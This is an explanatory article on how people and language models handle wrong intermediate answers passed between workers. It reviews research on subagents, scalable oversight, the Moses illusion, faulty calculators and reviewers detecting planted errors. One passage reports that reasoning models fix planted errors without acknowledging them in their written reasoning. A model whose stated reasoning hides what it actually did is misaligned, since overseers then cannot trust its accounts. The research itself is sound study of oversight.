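# When a wrong intermediate answer is accepted: how people and language models treat errors handed to them

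## What can happen when a worker is handed a wrong answer

An inherited error is a mistake that one worker makes and another builds on. It can arise wherever people or machines split a large question into parts and one worker uses another's answer as a premise. For example, a head office may add up totals that its branches sent in, or an engineer may design a beam for a load that a colleague calculated. Each worker, human or machine, is a node, and an intermediate answer that goes from one node to another is a subanswer. Upstream nodes supply subanswers and downstream nodes receive them. A node that hands out subquestions and combines the results is a parent, and the nodes that answer the subquestions are its children.

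The worker may be a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its prompt is all the text it receives, including instructions, the question and any material to work from. Developers now routinely let one model split a job and give parts of it to others. *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for one such toolkit from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The parent model writes a prompt for a "subagent", which normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, without the record of what it looked up or tried. If a subagent reads dozens of files and returns a short summary, the parent has only that summary to work from unless it opens the files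 itself.

This separation can be deliberate. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* describes "factored decomposition", in which a model breaks a question into simpler subquestions and answers each in a fresh context, so that stray information in the original question cannot sway the answers. But a child, which sees only its subquestion, cannot tell when its answer makes no sense in the context of the whole question, so only the parent can catch the mistake at that point.

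This matters to AI safety researchers because people may have to judge AI work that is too long or too difficult for any one person to check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Most existing proposals divide the judging. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how people check subtasks that are easier than the whole, and how their judgements are combined into a verdict on the main task. They also point out that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but on hard research questions experts will still disagree about some subtasks. A wrong judgement on a subtask then reaches people who never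 saw the evidence for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production, so what we know about their failures comes mainly from experiments.

### Forty crates of bottles

The task is to find the total number of bottles in a warehouse that holds 40 crates of 12 bottles and 60 loose bottles. A child node calculates the number of bottles in the crates and reports 460, but the correct number is 480. The parent node only has to add the 60 loose bottles.

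| Outcome | What the parent does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Adds 60 to 460 | 520, wrong |
| Correction | Replaces 460 with 480 and adds 60 | 540, right |
| Miscorrection | Doubts 460, replaces it with 470 and adds 60 | 530, wrong |
| Flag | States openly that 460 looks wrong | Any of these, or none |
| Silent recomputation | Multiplies 40 by 12 itself, ignores the 460 and does not mention it | 540, right |

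Acceptance needs a stricter definition than "the child and the parent were both wrong". *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long data analyses, calls acceptance a "cascade error" and sets three conditions for it. The later step must use the faulty result, it must contain no obvious new mistake of its own, and its answer would probably be right if someone corrected the earlier result. A parent that takes the 460, adds 60 and gets 510 would not qualify, because it has inherited one error and made another.

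A flag can accompany acceptance, correction or miscorrection, but not silent recomputation, where the parent never mentions the 460. The parent might report 520 and add that full crates of 12 cannot add up to 460. Someone who scores only the totals would mark this the same as 520 alone, though it is much more useful to the person who has to order the labels. The parent can also stop and ask. *AgentAsk* (2025), on teams of AI agents, compares a distorted intermediate result to a subtle formula error in a spreadsheet that makes every later chart wrong. It recommends a targeted request to verify the value at the handoff, before anything else depends on it.

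Silent recomputation gives the right total but is worse than correction, because the 460 stays on record and the next node that needs the number of bottles in crates may well use it.

### Three ways to notice

The parent can redo the work if it has the 40 and the 12 and can multiply them, but then it loses whatever effort the delegation was meant to save. That loss hardly matters with the bottles, but it matters a lot when the child has read dozens of files.

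The worker can instead judge whether the answer is plausible. Forty crates of roughly ten bottles hold roughly 400, so the worker would notice a report of 4,600 right away but not one of 460. A worker who knows that the crates are full and hold 12 bottles each can apply a stricter test, even without knowing the number of crates. The total must be a multiple of 12, and 460 is not.

Or the parent may have other information that conflicts with the answer, such as a delivery note for 480 bottles or a second child's count. The conflict means that at least one of the two figures is wrong, but the parent may trust the wrong one and replace a correct subanswer with it.

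Suppose instead that the parent learns only that the crates hold 460 bottles, that there are 60 more, and that it should give the total. It has no crate size, no delivery note and no reason to find 460 odd. If the crates really did hold 460 bottles, the parent would see the same text and respond the same way. More care or intelligence wouldn't help, because the parent has no information that distinguishes a case where the child is right from one where it is wrong. It can be suspicious of everything, but then it doubts good subanswers just as often as bad ones.

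An experiment by the nonprofit research group Ought (2020) shows how this happens with more natural material. An expert read a film review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations on the other side. Judges who had not read the review then each rated a single step. One false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers well enough. Remarks throughout the review indicated that they were older (one was a college graduate), but these were hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge could believe the claim without being careless. In such cases, according to Ought, the claim looks more than 60 percent likely given the quotation and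 less than 10 percent likely given the whole text.

The judges who rated a top-level claim were also told to assume that all its subclaims were true, so only whoever rated a subclaim was responsible for catching an error in it.

### Counting what the parent does

Three rates describe how well a parent handles the subanswers it receives. The detection rate is the share of wrong subanswers that it treats as doubtful. The false alarm rate is the share of right subanswers that it treats as doubtful. The correction rate given detection is the share of doubted wrong subanswers that it replaces with the right ones. If a parent receives 100 wrong subanswers, doubts 60 and repairs 30 of those, its detection rate is 60 percent, its correction rate given detection is 50 percent, and 70 errors remain unrepaired. For a parent with no way of noticing errors, the detection rate and the false alarm rate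 are equal.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six language models 24 multi-step tasks that required calling software tools, and interfered with one tool result in each affected run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a value in the right format with the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which Kraishan had tampered with nothing, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Some of the reports in those untampered trials were not false alarms, because the simulated environments produced real errors of their own, such as failed log-ins. In one pair of closely related models, Kraishan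 also tried adding a line to the prompt that told the model to check each result, and detection did not change. Our child's 460 is off by about 4 percent, a much smaller error than any of the altered numbers in that experiment.

The Ought experiment shows how much the rates can depend on the rule for pooling the judges' ratings. Under one rule, the judges rejected 16 of 25 false claims and 12 of 24 true ones. Under another, which Ought chose after seeing the data in order to let few false claims through, they rejected 24 of the 25 false claims and 14 of the 24 true ones. (Ought uses "false positive" for a false claim that the judges passed, which is a missed error, not a false alarm.) Both pairs of figures are only rough indications, because there were so few claims and the judges disagreed widely.

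A model can also detect an error without correcting it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had models debate one another or review their own answers to mathematics and science questions, and sorted the responses by whether the answer changed and whether it was right. Across the 14 combinations of model, test and procedure that they analysed, 53 to 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the questions were mostly hard for them, so that range may not carry over to current systems. How the researchers define detection matters more here. They count any changed answer as a detection, and they acknowledge that this cannot distinguish a deliberate revision from a fresh computation or from chance. By that standard, a parent that silently recomputed the bottles has detected the error, even if it paid no attention to the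 460.

These rates determine how many errors get through a check. Suppose the child is wrong with probability *e*, the parent has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, and the parent sends back every subanswer it doubts until one passes. If every attempt has the same odds, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If a child is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the check has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.04 / 0.715, or about 5.6 percent. The check therefore removes a little under half of the risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, prove in a more general setting that allowing more retries does not improve this figure. More retries make the process less likely to run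 out of attempts, but only a better child or a better check makes the accepted answers more trustworthy. Errors also accumulate along a chain, so after ten steps at 5.6 percent, the chance that every accepted answer is right is 56 percent. Under the condition Liu and colleagues derive, a guarantee of 95 percent over 100 steps requires fewer than about one wrong answer in 2,000 accepted ones, if no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

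### Why a right total proves little

An experimenter can plant the 460 in a language model's prompt, where it appears as a report from somebody else, or in the model's own reasoning. Most models do better on problems with several steps if they write out a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, in which it often backtracks and tries again. To put an error in a model's reasoning, researchers use prefilling, which means they write the beginning of the model's output themselves, such as "40 crates of 12 make 460 bottles", and the model has to continue from those words.

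In either case, a right final answer is weak evidence that the model noticed the error, though it is the obvious thing to score. Sometimes the error does not change the answer. If the question had been whether the warehouse holds more than 500 bottles, a parent that accepted the 460 would get 520 and correctly answer yes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of model reasoning that contain an error but end in a right answer, and in two of them the model was essentially lucky. In one, it used an incorrect frequency in a physics problem, but the values it had to count were below the threshold anyway, so the count was right. *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether each step of a model's reasoning follows from a text the model has received, finds that 49.5 percent of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reach the correct answer. One cause is that the model uses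 something it memorised that happens to match the expected answer.

Experimenters can rule out this kind of luck by choosing errors carefully. For *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the researchers checked by hand that each planted error would change the final answer if the model carried it forward. The bottle question meets this condition, since 460 leads to 520. A parent that answers 540 cannot have carried 460 forward, unless it made an addition mistake that happened to cancel the error.

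The total doesn't distinguish correction from silent recomputation, because it is 540 in both. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* separates them by what the model writes, and classes a recovery as unfaithful when the model reaches the right answer without identifying the error in its text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found such recoveries to be common in reasoning models after prefilling with a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6. On school-level arithmetic problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the error in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6 percent. Phan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models detect the error internally without putting it into words. They tested two other explanations,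 that the models remember the answers from training or solve the problem afresh at the end, and report that the pattern held in both tests.

Silent repair seems to be much rarer when nobody plants the error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for mistakes that models made themselves and then fixed without comment. The search found them only on problems the model had probably seen during training.

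## How readily people believe what they are told

A well-known experiment asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The question contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into a question or instruction. Someone who answers "two" has accepted it, much as the parent in the warehouse accepts the 460 bottles.

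### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts their experiments. In the first, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then asked four questions with a wrong name in them. Participants gave the expected wrong answer 52.3 percent of the time, although a check showed that they knew the relevant facts. In a second study, participants judged statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and the rate fell to 26.5 percent. A third study varied the name. The illusion was stronger for names closer in meaning to Noah, and it disappeared when the name was Nixon.

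Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They told some participants to take each question literally and others to overlook small inconsistencies. If people notice the name and then decide to ignore it, overlooking should be harder because it takes an extra step. But the participants told to overlook inconsistencies made fewer errors and answered faster.

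Speckmann and Unkelbach gave students no reason to overlook an error out of politeness. They asked 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong name, and explained that "can't say" was the right choice for a question that had no answer. The students still gave the expected wrong answer to 9.7 of the 20 distorted questions on average. They chose "can't say" for 7.9 of the distorted questions (a detection rate of about 39 percent) and for 2.1 of the 20 sound ones (a false alarm rate of about 11 percent). Both rates are a little uncertain, because some students may have confused "can't say" with "don't know", which was also an option. In later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, but they fell for the wrong names only slightly less often.

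A better supported explanation is partial matching. People compare only some of a question with what they remember, and answer if enough of it fits. Moses fits well because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God involving water. *The Moses illusion* describes a version with two passes, in which people make a quick comparison and inspect the question carefully only if that comparison flags a possible mismatch. This would explain why a wrong answer that resembles the right one is so hard to catch. On this account, people would notice the error in a report of 4,600 bottles, as they do with Nixon, but miss it in a report of 460, as they do with Moses.

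### Belief first, or checking first

The Moses illusion leaves open whether people normally check a statement before they believe it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced two opposite answers to Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that a person first understands a statement and then decides whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that the person may or may not go on to reject it. Gilbert and colleagues compared Spinoza's version of the mind to a library that labels only its fiction. A new novel looks like a factual book until the librarian has read it and attached the label. The two theories predict the same result if the librarian has time to finish, but different results if somebody interrupts.

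So Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people. They told 35 students that the experiment was about learning Hopi, a Native American language. A computer displayed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". The nouns were invented so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the word "true" or "false", and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students had to say which statements were true.

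The interruption made almost no difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55 percent of the time without it and 58 percent with it. But students correctly identified only 35 percent of false statements with the interruption, compared with 55 percent without it, and the share they remembered as true rose from 21 to 33 percent. A general habit of guessing "true" would not explain this, because when students misjudged statements they had never seen, they more often called them false. The evidence is limited, though, because each student saw only two false statements with an interruption.

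Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether statements marked as false affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false, and then recommended a prison term. Some also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, these busy readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. For readers without the extra task, the averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years. Philosophers who side with Spinoza rely on evidence like this. *Belief* argues that people later reason from what they take in while busy, as they would from any other belief. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what they hear even when they know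 it to be false.

In both experiments the participants learned which statements were false, but a downstream worker usually does not. The results therefore apply most directly to cases where someone has flagged an error. If somebody flags the 460 while the parent is busy with something else, the parent may remember the number and forget that it was flagged.

The main rival theory is that people check both the content and the source of what they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues named these checks epistemic vigilance in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*. They argue that communicating as much as people do would be too risky if they believed everything, because others would exploit them. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still loosely watch where they are going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

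People check the source by judging whether the speaker knows about the subject and is being honest. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. People check the content against related beliefs, which come to mind as they understand the sentence. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that becoming a doctor takes many years, so you have to doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil's job. Checking content takes little effort because it uses only beliefs that are already active, but for the same reason it misses conflicts with anything else you know. Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, and Dan Sperber have argued that reasoning evolved largely so that people could produce arguments for vigilant listeners and judge the arguments they hear.

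Sperber and colleagues object that Gilbert's participants had no reason to be vigilant, because they could conclude nothing from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated the interruption experiment with 20 students and statements about people in photographs. Some statements were informative if false. For instance, learning that somebody does not own a television suggests that they are unusual, whereas learning that somebody does not drink tea for breakfast suggests very little about them. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true only when knowing they were false was uninformative. In a second experiment, students recognised words related to a statement faster if they knew it was true than if they did not yet know whether it was. There should have been no difference if understanding a statement meant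 believing it.

Prior knowledge also affects whether people believe a claim. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, found that people who had relevant beliefs could reject false claims efficiently, even while a second task distracted them. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, replicated the Hopi experiment and added implausible statements. The bias towards "true" did not hold for these statements, which participants seemed to register as false from the start.

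This evidence counts heavily against the claim that people accept everything at first. It is less reassuring for anyone who delegates work, because a subanswer often resembles a statement about twyrins. The parent has no prior belief about how many bottles the crates hold, and 460 is plausible. Checking the source doesn't help much either. Sperber and colleagues regard dishonesty as a bigger problem for listeners than incompetence, and a child node that is honest and usually right would pass a check for either. They also allow that people may have some bias towards accepting what they hear. The two theories therefore predict much the same behaviour for the 460.

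### A calculator that gives wrong answers

A calculator has no motive to deceive and almost never makes a mistake, so people have little reason to be wary of it. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to certain problems, a method that researchers have since adapted for language models. LaCour and her colleagues told the students who used the calculator that they were helping to test a tutoring program, and did not ask them to look for errors.

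The first study had 240 undergraduates, half with a working calculator and half with a faulty one. They solved six problems, and the faulty calculator added 15 percent to the answers to the third and fifth. Some students saw bare arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942. Others saw the same calculation as a word problem, such as the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The fifth problem was either 6,766 divided by 12 or the price of one credit hour for a student who paid $6,766 for twelve. For half the students, the calculator also waited four seconds before displaying an answer, which might have encouraged them to estimate it first.

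LaCour and colleagues counted three behaviours as suspicion:

- overriding, when a student typed in the whole problem, saw the wrong answer and entered the right one instead;
- re-checking, when a student typed the calculation in at least twice (the calculator repeated its error each time);
- reporting suspicion in a comment box at the end.

Either of the first two was enough to count a student as "suspicious" on that problem. The rates below therefore measure detection and are a poor guide to correction, since a student who typed the sum twice and then entered the wrong answer anyway still counted as suspicious. The rates cover only students who used the calculator for that problem.

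| Calculation | Right answer | Answer shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 in Study 1, then 114 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 in Study 1, then about 1,240 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | not used | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | not used | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

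In the first study, only 4 of the 120 students with a faulty calculator reported suspicion at the end. Students with a working calculator almost never re-checked the same two problems, so false alarms were also rare. Neither the delay nor the everyday wording made a significant difference.

In the second study, with 120 students at another university, LaCour and colleagues raised the error to 120 percent, which made the grandmother 114 years old. They also added two problems whose answers broke a basic rule, such as a negative product of two negative numbers. Suspicion rose, with 47 students reporting it at the end, but the rule-breaking answers were no easier to notice than the large errors.

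The everyday wording now had a strong effect. When the researchers compared the studies, the larger error significantly raised suspicion only in combination with that wording. This is consistent with people checking content against beliefs that are already active, since most people have some beliefs about how long grandmothers live but few have any about the number 114. If this holds beyond the two problems that came in both versions, errors are harder to notice when a child returns a bare number than when it also says what the number stands for.

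In all three studies, students who did better on a separate 28-question test about numbers and probability were more likely to become suspicious, although they were no less likely to use the calculator in the first place.

The third study repeated the second with 122 students and a prize. Twelve students drawn at random from the top 15 percent of performers would each receive a $5 gift card. The average score on the numeracy test was 16.6, against 14.4 in the first two studies, but suspicion of the calculator was not significantly higher than in the second. LaCour and colleagues conclude that a lack of motivation does not explain why students miss the errors. However, they did not assign students at random to the study with the prize, which weakens the comparison, and a small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive. Still, the result agrees with the small effect of money on the Moses illusion.

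### Quiz experts with AI teammates

People who take advice from an AI system usually know that it makes mistakes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams over 24 matches, with 16 AI agents to choose from. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The question writers targeted weaknesses of both people and AI.

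Each team chose two agents. On "bonus" questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each agent's answer, with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues report in the preprint that the players' first answer was right 42.8 percent of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answer 59.4 percent, and the players' final answer 81.7 percent.

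The published version gives a rate of 1.5 percent for over-reliance, in which players give up a right answer for an agent's wrong one, and 3.7 percent for under-reliance, in which players with a wrong answer fail to adopt an agent's right one. (The preprint has 1.7 and 3.9 percent.) Both rates are low, but over-reliance by this definition can only happen to players who already have the right answer. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had. The players then adopted an agent's answer 96.3 percent of the time, and the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of those cases, none of which count as over-reliance. Adopting the agent's answer was probably sensible, since a wrong guess was no worse than no answer, but a parent that cannot do the child's work itself is in the same situation.

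Agreement misled the players more than anything else. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10 percent. When one agent gave the same wrong answer as a player and the other gave the right one, the player failed to adopt the right answer 60.7 percent of the time. A second opinion is one of the few ways to notice an error without redoing the work, but here it often confirmed the error.

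The players also judged whether the agents were reliable. On "tossup" questions, an agent could answer on its own, at the risk of losing points, and the team could mute it for the rest of the game. One team asked to mute an agent right after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. However, 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, when the agent may already have lost the team points.

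When players and agents disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' stated confidence was barely more accurate than chance. The explanations were more useful, but players tended to choose those that quoted the question or shared its wording, even though coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question were better signs of a right answer.

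## How many planted errors reviewers find in code, text and accounts

The students who used the faulty calculator had no reason to look for errors, but programmers who review a colleague's code, referees of scientific journals and auditors are supposed to look for them. Researchers test these reviewers with planted errors because they need to know the total number of errors to calculate the share found. In most of these experiments, a reviewer working alone misses at least a third of the errors, and referees of medical papers miss more than two thirds.

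### Computer code

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students search short programs for faults. The four programs contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made many of them, and the researchers added others to two of the programs. The faults ranged from a spelling mistake in an error message ("word to long") to a routine that returned a list's length as one less than it was.

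Each person examined three programs, using a different method for each. In code reading, they read the program to work out what each part did, then compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs they chose using the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every line run, and saw the specification only afterwards.

On average, people found 50 percent of the faults in a program, but individual results ranged from none to all. The professionals also averaged 50 percent. They found 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. A tester who runs a program can miss a fault because the chosen inputs don't trigger it or because the tester overlooks its effects. The testers' inputs triggered 68 percent of the faults, but the testers reported only 70 percent of those. So they failed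 to report roughly a fifth of all faults even though those faults were visible in the output.

The professionals thought they had found 75 percent of the faults. Those who had read the code could judge fairly well how thorough they had been, but the functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. This matters if a parent asks a reviewer how much checking is still needed, because reviewers know which errors they found but not how many are left.

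Other experiments with code give lower rates. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites one by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals caught 23 percent of the planted errors and teams of three caught 44 percent. The best team caught 63 percent. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives 20 to 40 percent as the range for a single inspector. It lists Basili and Selby among its sources for this range, but their overall average was 50 percent, and the professionals' average for code reading works out at about 60 percent.

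Security flaws are a special problem because a program with one may work perfectly until somebody attacks it. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more only because they were more willing to call something a flaw. In an online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, looked for code that failed to check what users typed in. They did much better when the code made an attack easy to picture. Prompting them and letting them review the code again helped, but many still missed the flaw if it did not fit a familiar kind of attack.

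### Text and scientific papers

Proofreaders do better than most other reviewers. Across the experiments that Panko summarises, they caught 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of more complex ones, with lower rates for long words and difficult material. A mistake that produces another real word, such as "form" for "from", is harder to catch than a misspelling like "recieve". *The generation effect in reading and proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) found that students were worse at finding errors in their own essays than in somebody else's.

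People can still make mistakes with an automatic checker, because they have to judge what it reports. Panko describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues (2005) in which students who used a grammar checker ended up with more grammatical errors than students without one. They had often miscorrected their text by accepting the checker's incorrect suggestions.

Referees of scientific papers look for errors of a different kind, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn modified a paper that a medical journal had already accepted to contain eight weaknesses, then sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. A few found four or five, and quite a lot found none. Knowing who the authors were or having to sign the report made no significant difference.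 One group did not know it was in a study, so the low numbers are unlikely to be due to referees treating the task as an exercise.

A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 referees the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, referees found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In *Keep calm and carry on*, Houghton (2022) reports that they found only about one of the five minor errors per paper. The standard deviation for major errors was nearly two, so many referees must have found one or none and others four or five.

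Houghton points out that some referees recommended rejection before listing every error, which would make the counts too low. That probably happened, but it cannot explain most of the misses, because referees who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Referees caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not.

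The *BMJ* trial also tested whether training helps. Some referees attended a course, some worked through a training package on their own and some had no training. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes more open peer review, reports that both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but that the advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of referee training and concluded that it may make referees slightly better at detecting errors.

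### Accounts

A spreadsheet is the closest of these materials to the warehouse example, because its cells contain subanswers that other cells use. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three, and took care to prevent them from rushing. Alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors, and they were overconfident about how well they had done. The groups reached 83 percent, but only by combining the errors their members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had caught earlier.

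Reviewers tend to miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everybody, so three reviewers find fewer between them than they would if their chances were independent. If each student had an independent 63 percent chance of finding each error, three students would find 95 percent between them (1 − 0.37³), but the actual figure is lower. The same calculation for the code inspectors in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment gives 54 percent for a team of three, but the real teams caught 44 percent.

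Some errors are much harder to find than others. In an experiment by Anderson (2004), which Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10 percent of them found the three hardest, and half of the errors had detection rates below 40 percent. More than 40 percent of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, 113 business students looked for eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. They found about half, and those who had the spreadsheet on paper found more than those who saw it only on a screen.

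### A language model's reasoning

People who use language models now often have to check a model's written reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people can find one planted error in such reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, presented the solutions in six formats, and planted either a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions.

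The 50 participants came from university courses. In the part of the study on errors, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, and some of the solutions contained an error. For each solution, they had to pick the step that contained the error, or answer "no error" or "I cannot determine". Any answer except "no error" counted as detection.

| Format of the solution | Detected an error | Picked the right step | False alarms |
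|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Subquestions, answered in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

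Overall, participants detected an error in 94 percent of flawed solutions but picked the right step in only 63 percent. Lim and colleagues report higher rates for picking the right step because they exclude cases in which people named no step. Of the participants who picked the right step, only 39 percent also correctly described what was wrong with it. Sensing that something is wrong may be enough to send an answer back, but it is not much help to a parent who has to repair it.

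The detection rate of 94 percent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and in most formats about half of the solutions contained one. They also saw the same problem six times, so a correct solution could reveal the error in another.

The differences between formats are less certain. Participants most often chose the format with a plan as the most helpful overall and the one with subquestions as the easiest for locating errors, but they did best with plain step-by-step reasoning. The subquestion format is especially relevant here because each answer becomes a premise for the next. Its false alarm rate was more than twice that of step-by-step reasoning, but the counts were only five and two. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers planted errors in general-knowledge problems in only two of the formats.

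### The fields side by side

| Material | Reviewers | Errors in each item | Share found by one person | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, Basili and Selby | 32 professionals, 42 students | 6 to 12, some planted | 50% | 0 to 100% between reviewers |
| Spelling, Panko | Several experiments | Not stated | 81% simple, 66% complex | Lower for long words |
| Medical paper, Godlee and colleagues | 221 referees | 8 | 25% | Many found none, a few found 4 or 5 |
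| Medical papers, Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 referees per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 29 to 34% of major errors | Standard deviation of nearly 2 errors |
| Spreadsheet, Panko | 60 students | 8 | 63% | 83% in groups of three |
| Model reasoning, Lim and colleagues | 50 participants | 1 | 63% located | 44 to 88% between formats |

The rates in the table depend on how difficult the experimenters made the errors, and Anderson's results show that rates can differ greatly even within a single spreadsheet. The referees were also writing a report on the whole paper, while the students only had to find errors. The table therefore doesn't show that referees are worse at their job than students with a spreadsheet.

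### Why reviewers miss errors

Errors of form are generally easier to find than errors of meaning. A reviewer can see that a word is misspelled without understanding the sentence, but has to know what a formula is for to see that it is the wrong one. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people found about 65 percent of the faults in calculations, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, but only about 25 percent of the faults in how a program used its data, such as a wrong position for the last item in a list. There were only three faults of the second kind. Schroter and colleagues similarly found that referees were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

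Reviewers in Basili and Selby's study found 52 percent of omissions and 51 percent of other faults, although Panko warns that reviewers rarely detect omissions, especially if the author misunderstood the situation. The two rates were probably similar because the reviewers had a specification of what the program should do. Structural testers, who did not see the specification until they had finished running the program, found only 39 percent of the omissions. A parent that receives a subanswer usually has no such specification, so the lower rate may be a better guide to how many omissions it would notice.

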